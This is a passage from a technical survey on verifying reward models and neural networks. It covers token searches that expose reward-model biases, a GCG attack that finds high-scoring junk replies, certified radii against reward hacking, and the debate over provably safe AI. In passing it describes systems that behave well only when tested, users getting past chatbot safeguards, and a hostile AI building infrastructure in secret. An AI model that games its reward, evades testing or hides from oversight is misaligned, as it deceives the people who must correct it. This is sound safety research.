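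This search runs the network itself, so it needs no encoding, relaxation or separate allowance for rounding. For one-token replies to that prompt, the highest and lowest scores it finds are the true extremes.

The results differ widely between models. One developer trained two of the smaller models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma model's highest-scoring token is "LOVE", and the Llama model's is "freedom". The Gemma model gives its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. Most of the Llama model's lowest-scoring tokens are fragments of computer code, but its second-lowest, out of about 128,000, is "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that the model learned to penalise names of minority groups because they appear more often in the responses that people rejected during training.

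A ranking like this shows what the model scores highly, but someone still has to judge whether the scores are wrong. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 people have chosen between pairs of items taken from Wikipedia. A typical reward model puts a random pair of items in the same order as the website's users about 65% of the time, while two reward models agree with each other about 78% of the time. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users aren't a representative sample and they saw pictures, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

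The same study tried "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". Some tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both the best and the worst thing ever. A language model trained on such scores might learn to give these evasive answers. More common words also tended to score higher, partly because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for that, the effect was clear in only two of the ten models for "best" but in eight for "worst".

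### Tracing the differences to the base model

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, an overlapping team (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the Gemma and Llama models differ. They scored the same ten reward models on 54 prompts, half about good things and half about bad things, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "freedom") or communion (such as "love" and "friends"). On the prompts about good things, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the prompts about bad things.

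The language models that the reward models started from show the same difference. The follow-up compares them by solving the formula for perfect optimisation for the reward. If RLHF had turned the first model into the second, the reward for a reply would be, up to a constant, proportional to log q − log p, where p and q are the reply's probabilities under the first and second models. One can therefore run the token search on any pair of language models, even if neither has a reward model.

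The raw difference gives extreme values to junk tokens that both models almost never write. If p is 10^-12 and q is 10^-9, for instance, the difference is 6.9. The team therefore multiplied the difference by the average of p and q. In the comparison from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" then had the highest score and "Love" had the second-lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tried.

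Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both families on identical data and report that the difference was surprisingly durable. Some of what the exhaustive search found therefore doesn't come from the human comparisons.

### What one token leaves open

Exhaustive search can't go much further than one token, and real responses have hundreds. With Gemma's large vocabulary, even searching every three-token sequence would take more than 500 years at a million runs per second.

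For longer replies, the 2025 study switched to a modified version of the GCG attack from the previous section. On the small Gemma model, the highest-scoring single token is "LOVE", at 4.562. The attack found a three-token reply, a marker for bold text followed by "LIFE.", that scores 9.445. Under the comparison formula, a lead of 4.9 points means that people should prefer the three-token reply to "LOVE" more than 99% of the time, which is hard to believe.

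The one-token maximum is therefore a poor guide to the three-token maximum. The 9.445 score comes from an attack, so it is only a lower bound on the three-token maximum. When the prompt no longer asked for one word, the attack's best reply was an ungrammatical string beginning "Ultimate answer & undervalued", which scored 9.680.

Training may never reach such strings, because the penalty in RLHF discourages replies that the original language model would rarely write. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how their findings apply to a trained language model.

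### Planning and design with learned objectives

Outside language, researchers have used mixed-integer programs to optimise learned objectives exactly. *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models* (Say, Sanner and Thiébaux, 2019) uses one to plan sequences of actions, such as how much water to release from a set of reservoirs. A small ReLU network, trained on past data, predicts the next state from the current state and action. The program contains a copy of the network for every time step and maximises the total reward. The reward is a known formula, so the errors come from the predicted states, and a plan can look good because the network is wrong about what the actions will do.

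Papalexopoulos, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Discrete Black-Box Optimization using Mixed-Integer Programming*, search for good designs when testing a design is expensive. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a network with 16 hidden neurons to predict the value of a design from the tests so far.
2. Use a MIP solver to find the untested design with the highest predicted value.
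3. Test that design.
4. Add the result to the data.

The table shows how large these searches were. Each search uses one copy of the network per time step. For the planning problems, a range of times covers the plain big-M encoding and a version with extra constraints.

| Problem | ReLUs × copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoirs, 3 | 32 × 500 | optimum proved in 33 to 100 s |
| Reservoirs, 4 | 32 × 500 | optimum proved in 110 to 301 s |
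| Heating and cooling, 3 rooms | 32 × 100 | optimum proved in 88 to 260 s |
| Heating and cooling, 6 rooms | 32 × 100 | gap of about 0.1% after 6,000 s |
| Navigation, two mazes | 64 × 100 | no plan found in 6,000 s |
| Designs without constraints | 16 × 1 | optimum proved in 8 s on average |
| Designs with 400 yes/no choices | 16 × 1 | optimum proved in 17 s on average |

The number of ReLUs is again a poor predictor of how hard a program is to solve. The reservoir programs have 16,000 ReLUs in total and the navigation programs have 6,400, but the solver proved an optimum for the reservoirs within minutes and found no plan for the mazes.

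The extra constraints in the planning problems come from what Say and colleagues call reward potentials. For each hidden neuron, they compute one number for when it is active and one for when it is inactive, chosen so that the sum over all neurons is never less than the reward for that step. This gives the solver an upper bound on the reward that depends only on the activation pattern. The constraints reduced the number of cases the solver had to settle from 289,529 to 2,501 in the problem with three rooms, but they only added work in the one with three reservoirs, where the solver had already found the optimum without splitting the problem into cases.

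In the design problems, a proved optimum is the best design according to the small network. Papalexopoulos and colleagues state that this guarantees nothing about the true objective. However, their method tests each design it proposes, so errors in the network don't last. In the earlier example, the solver would propose x = 3, and the test would return −1. The next network could be x − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which fits the old data and the new point and happens to equal the true value everywhere.

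Papalexopoulos and colleagues compared exact search with an evolutionary search that used the same kind of network, and exact search did at least as well on 22 of 30 problems. A stronger search helps when someone checks its answers against the true objective and corrects the model. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains against it, so a stronger search mainly finds more of the reward model's errors.

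### Learned rewards inside a Markov process

*Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) covers Markov processes whose rewards can be learned. A Markov process moves between states at random, with a fixed probability for each move, and earns a reward in each state. In a medical model, the states might be stages of a disease, and the reward might be the cost of treatment. Maaz and Chan let trained models predict both the rewards and the probabilities from a patient's characteristics. They then search a chosen group for the patient with the highest or lowest expected total reward.

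Suppose a patient earns a reward of 1 for each year alive, with later years discounted by 10% per year. If p is the predicted probability of surviving each year, the total v satisfies

v = 1 + 0.9·p·v.

If p ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 over the group, v ranges from about 1.8 to 5.3. Both p and v are unknown during the search, so their product makes the program bilinear, which is harder to solve than a linear one. Before the main search, Maaz and Chan compute bounds on the predictions and use them to bound v. They report that this makes the search up to 100 times faster than a leading solver on its own.

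The result is a proven limit on the expected total for every patient in the group, if the learned models are right. For models that output probabilities through a logistic function or softmax, the method also relies on the solver's piecewise-linear approximations.

### Keeping the search near the data

Restricting the search to the data range fixed the example with ReLU(x). Optimisation researchers call such a restricted range a trust region, because it contains only inputs where they have some reason to trust the model. For numerical inputs, the region can be a box around the data or all points within a set distance of a known point.

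A similar limit is possible for designs made of yes/no choices. For each choice, let z be 1 if the new design has "yes" and 0 if it has "no". Adding z for every choice that was "no" in a tested design, and 1 − z for every choice that was "yes", gives the number of choices that differ between the two designs. Papalexopoulos and colleagues require this number to be at least 1 for every tested design, so that the solver proposes something new. Requiring it to be at most 5 for one tested design would instead keep the search within five changes of that design. Keeping the search close to at least one of several tested designs requires an extra binary variable for each tested design.

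The two planning and design studies constrain which actions or designs are allowed, but neither uses a limit of this kind. Maaz and Chan let the user specify any region made of finitely many flat-sided pieces, such as all patients under 18 or over 65. A box around the training data would also be such a region.

Such a box can still contain inputs unlike any in the data, as the boxes around harmful prompts did in the previous section. A tighter region reduces this risk, but it may exclude the best input. If the data in the example had stopped at 0.6, a search restricted to the data would have returned 0.6.

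### A certified radius for the last layer

Ono and colleagues try to reduce reward hacking by identifying which of the reward model's judgements are fragile. In the training procedure they start from, the language model writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If an error in the reward model gives an advantage the wrong sign, the language model learns the opposite of what it should.

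As in the safety classifiers, the last layer is a weighted sum, so the score is w·h + b, where h is the transformer's list of features for a prompt and response. Ono and colleagues perturb only the weights w and leave the text and the transformer unchanged. If g is the group's average of h, the advantage is w·(h − g). Changing w by δ changes the advantage by δ·(h − g), which is never larger than the length of δ times the length of h − g. The sign therefore can't change as long as δ is shorter than

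radius = |advantage| / length of (h − g).

For example, let w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and take three responses whose average features are (0, 0):

| Features | Advantage | Radius | Multiplier for ε = 0.75 | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| (−6, −4) | −6 | 0.83 | 0.10 | −0.59 |

The first two responses have the same score, but the second also differs from the average in a feature that has zero weight in w. Moving w a distance of 0.6, to (0.64, −0.48), would reduce the second response's advantage to zero.

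The training method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius. This gives the advantage furthest towards the opposite sign that any weights within a distance ε of w would produce. Responses with a large radius keep most of their influence. Those with a radius below ε get a negative multiplier, so training uses an advantage of the opposite sign to the one the reward model gave.

The method chooses ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of the responses, 40% in one set of tests, falls below it. A small radius means that the sign is uncertain, not that it is wrong, so the case for reversing these updates depends on the experiments.

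The radius guarantee applies to one response in one group and covers only changes to the last layer. It doesn't show that weights that matched human preferences would lie within the radius. Ono and colleagues also prove that, to a first approximation, letting all the reward model's weights change cannot enlarge the radius. Still, in their tests, responses with a larger radius tended to keep their sign when the whole model was perturbed, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

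### Does the radius reduce reward hacking?

Ono and colleagues measured true quality using a separate, usually larger model as a stand-in for human judgement. In one test, they trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, to summarise online posts. The stand-in rated the model's summaries above human-written ones in 21% of cases with the standard method and 60% with the new method. The new method scored highest in five of six settings. In the sixth, it reached 66% and a rival method reached 78%.

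With the standard method, the stand-in's score peaked and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, as in the ReLU(x) example. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but the new method's final stand-in score was still higher than that peak. The new method still needed the KL penalty. With β reduced to 0.001, the stand-in's score collapsed under both methods.

For every method they compared, Ono and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best results according to the stand-in. A developer would need a separate measure of true quality to do the same. In the tests with the smaller language models, the stand-in was also one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues had searched token by token. The stand-in is a learned score with its own errors, so agreement with it is only indirect evidence that people would prefer the results.

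### How much of a reward model has anyone verified?

None of these works completely verifies a full language-model reward model. The token search covers the whole network, but only for one-token replies to particular prompts. The certified radius applies to responses of any length, but only to the last layer and to responses the language model has already written. A complete verification would have to bound the score over a large set of ordinary responses. Strict bounds were already too loose to certify anything in the second layer of GPT-2. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about a sixteenth as many parameters as the smallest reward model in the token search.

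A verifier would also need a specification that someone can write down without knowing the true value of every response. One example is a requirement that replacing the name of one ethnic group with another never changes the score by more than a set amount. Like global robustness, this requirement compares two runs of the same network. For one-token replies to a fixed prompt, the existing token scores would be enough to check it.

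## Is a proof over a specified region worth having?

A finished search shows only whether the network has the property that someone specified. For an image classifier, whether a change of a given size can alter the label is close to what the user wants to know. For a system that gives advice or acts on its own, nobody has a formula for acceptable behaviour, and researchers disagree about how much a proof is worth in that case.

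### The specification objection

Christiano listed verification as one possible way to improve an AI system's worst-case behaviour in a 2018 post. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment, also included in his *Alignment Newsletter #43* (2019). He wrote that the specification problem "seems like a deal-breaker, unless combined with other methods", because nobody can write down a good specification of what we want. A verifier could still prove that a system meets a specification, but that specification might not capture what we want.

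Christiano's post had already suggested getting round this by using a second model as the specification. Suppose a slow model s is trustworthy but too expensive to run continuously, and a fast model f is meant to imitate it. A verifier could try to prove that their outputs differ by at most 0.1 throughout the region. If it succeeds, and s is never wrong by more than 0.2 in that region, then f is never wrong by more than 0.3 there. Ladner and Althoff proved bounds of this kind on how far a layer of GPT-2 can differ from its simpler imitation.

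Shah agreed that this could work in theory but expected it to take a lot of resources, because most verification techniques rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification. If the specification is a network, the verifier can encode both networks in one program, which is larger and harder to solve. If it is a group of people, they can judge only a few cases, and someone has to extrapolate from those to the whole region. A learned judge does that, but like reward models, it can be badly wrong far from its training data. The proof justifies trusting f only if there is a separate reason to trust s.

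Another reply is to verify narrow properties that people can state. Nobody can define good driving completely, but "the car never hits the barrier in this simulation" is a precise condition.

### The case for guaranteed safety

The most developed argument for proofs comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
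- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Most of the specifications in earlier sections concerned only a network's inputs and outputs, so they needed no world model. But harm usually depends on what happens after the output. For example, whether a controller's command to brake is safe depends on the car's speed and the state of the road, so a proof about collisions has to model both.

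Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got past its safety measures within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theoretical understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

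They accept that specifications are hard to write, and that a rough stand-in for "harm" may fail when a strong optimiser works against it. But they point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal. Some useful properties are much easier to state than "do no harm". Their examples include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in one place.

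The world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 37% with ε = 0.001 and 99.9% with ε = 0.000001, so a long-running system needs an extremely accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues count the reliance on an explicit model as a strength, since every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and this one makes them explicit. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest that the model list a set of possible human behaviours and that the verifier check all of them.

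### The case against

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have such a model for the threats that matter most. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

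Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of its starting state. Scientists who mapped one-millionth of a human brain collected 1.4 petabytes of data.

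Even a correct proof about a DNA synthesizer would apply only to its design. A buyer would still have to check that the physical machine matches that design, down to its wiring. A user of a chatbot on a remote server has no way to make the equivalent check.

A commenter on the post objected that Dickson had attacked a broader claim than the paper's. It would take a simulated body to prove that no DNA sequence a machine makes could ever hurt anyone, but not to prove that the machine rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. The objection is fair, but the narrower proof gives no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

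Another commenter explained that a programmer can prove that a program does what its author intended, because the proof concerns only that program. But proving that it never harms anything else would require describing everything it might harm. For example, a sequence of ordinary database requests could trigger an unknown bug on somebody else's server, and no specification can list bugs that nobody has found.

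Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, replied that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify. He said his own aim was to protect infrastructure, including the hardware that AI systems run on, from attack by those systems. An untrusted AI could then write software together with a proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the software. When another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure in secret, Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

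The two sides therefore agree more about narrow guarantees than their titles suggest. Dickson also wants engineers to keep verifying code, especially in systems that run power plants and water treatment. They disagree about whether many narrow guarantees would together protect against a capable AI system that is trying to cause harm, and nobody has shown that they would.

Other critics have taken similar positions. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic supported using AI to write verified software but denied that this could replace other work on AI safety. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical, partly because even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone is weak evidence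 for this, since finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is also NP-complete and verifiers solve thousands of such problems. Max Tegmark, another of the paper's authors, went furthest in the opposite direction. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he proposed making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

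### A research programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Part of the programme was going to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning the approach needs. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that ARIA would probably have chosen no team, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon.

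Later evidence supports part of that forecast. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that might take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help write proofs. His doubts were about the world model and the specification, and faster programming doesn't remove them.

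The programme has since moved towards uses where people can state what they want. The revised thesis mentions balancing an energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to try proofs, but they are only plans and don't yet show that the method works for a general-purpose AI system.

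### Randomised smoothing

Often the specification is clear but the network is too large for an exact search. Randomised smoothing can then give a guarantee that holds with high probability. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019, and Ono and colleagues apply its idea of a certified radius to reward models.

The method builds a new classifier out of the old one. To label an input x, it makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common label. The noise in each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The new classifier's label can't change within the radius

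R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. If one knows only that pB is at most 1 − pA, this becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so if 84% of the noisy copies get the same label, the radius is about σ.

The formula is derived from the worst possible network. Moving x by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. The leading label loses the most votes if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). That share stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

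The user can't compute pA exactly and has to estimate it from a sample. The table shows, at 99.9% confidence, the best possible case, in which every copy gets the same label.

| Noisy copies | pA is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Doing a thousand times as many runs increases the radius only by a factor of about two and a half. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it makes the network less accurate because it has to recognise noisier inputs.

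The guarantee covers every change to x whose straight-line length is below R. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, a radius of 0.5 allows one number to change by 0.5 or all of them to change by 0.009. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones on average. The method works on networks of any size because it only runs them. But the guarantee applies only to the new classifier, and the original network may still change its label after a tiny change to x. For text, this kind of noise can be added only to embeddings, so the defences described earlier delete or change tokens instead.

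### What a clean test record shows

A simpler approach is to run the system on n independent random inputs and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in that many tests more than 95% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure.

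Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The test supports little more than "probably", because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing it. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure.

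The limit holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* states the same condition for average-case guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars, and the miles already driven would then be weaker evidence of how safe later driving will be.

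Redundancy can lower the limit. If two filters each miss one harmful prompt in a thousand and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in a million. But an attacker looks for prompts that fool both, so one can't assume the mistakes are independent under attack.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, studied how to estimate the probability of outputs that random sampling would almost never produce. They compared two approaches on small transformers, using precisely defined input distributions.

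Importance sampling looks for inputs that are likely to fail, samples more often near them, and corrects the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling. In the running example with a constant of 1.99, about 0.25% of the square violates the specification, and a hundred random points usually miss it. Drawing all hundred points from the strip where x1 is above 0.98, which is 1% of the square, would give about 25 violations. Multiplying that 25% by the strip's 1% share of the square gives the correct rate, 0.25%. But if there were also violations outside the strip, the estimate would be too low, and there would be no way to tell from the sample.

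The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how likely a failure is without having to find one. It fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region of failure. For instance, if a margin follows a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, it falls below zero about three times in ten million. This estimate depends entirely on the curve's shape far from any observed data, and the curves that Kezins and colleagues fitted to harmful prompts have the same weakness.

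Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. Neither method gives a proven upper limit on the failure rate in general, and both could miss a hidden trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

ARC has since made this kind of estimate central to its plans, as *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains. ARC aims to build an estimator of how often a model would cause a catastrophe, make the estimator hard for the model to fool, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. One of ARC's working principles is that, for any network design, some method that analyses the weights should do at least as well as sampling. The principle currently concerns average performance over networks with random weights, so it would not guarantee an accurate estimate for a particular trained network.

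### Rare failures and strong optimisers

A low failure rate is reassuring only if nothing is looking for the failures. If one input in a million fails, someone who tries a million random inputs has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and someone who tries ten million is almost certain to.

Gradient search needs far fewer attempts than random sampling. In the example with a constant of 1.99, a gradient search from a random starting point finds a violation about 75% of the time, while a random point is a violation only 0.25% of the time.

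Training can have the same effect without an attacker. Suppose a language model writes a certain kind of bad reply once in a billion times, and the reward model scores those replies one point higher than all others. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, perfect optimisation multiplies the odds of a bad reply by e^20, or about 485 million, so about one reply in three would be bad. A developer who sampled a hundred million replies before this training would probably have seen no bad ones.

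Greater ability doesn't necessarily remove such failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that game-playing systems with superhuman average performance have been highly vulnerable to opponents that search for their weaknesses. It suggests that worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance.

A proof over a region holds for every input in it, however the input is chosen. With the original constant of 2.5, the running example's margin is at least 0.5 on the whole square, so no optimiser can find a violation there. An optimiser can still find one outside the square, for example at (3, 0), where the margin is −3.5.
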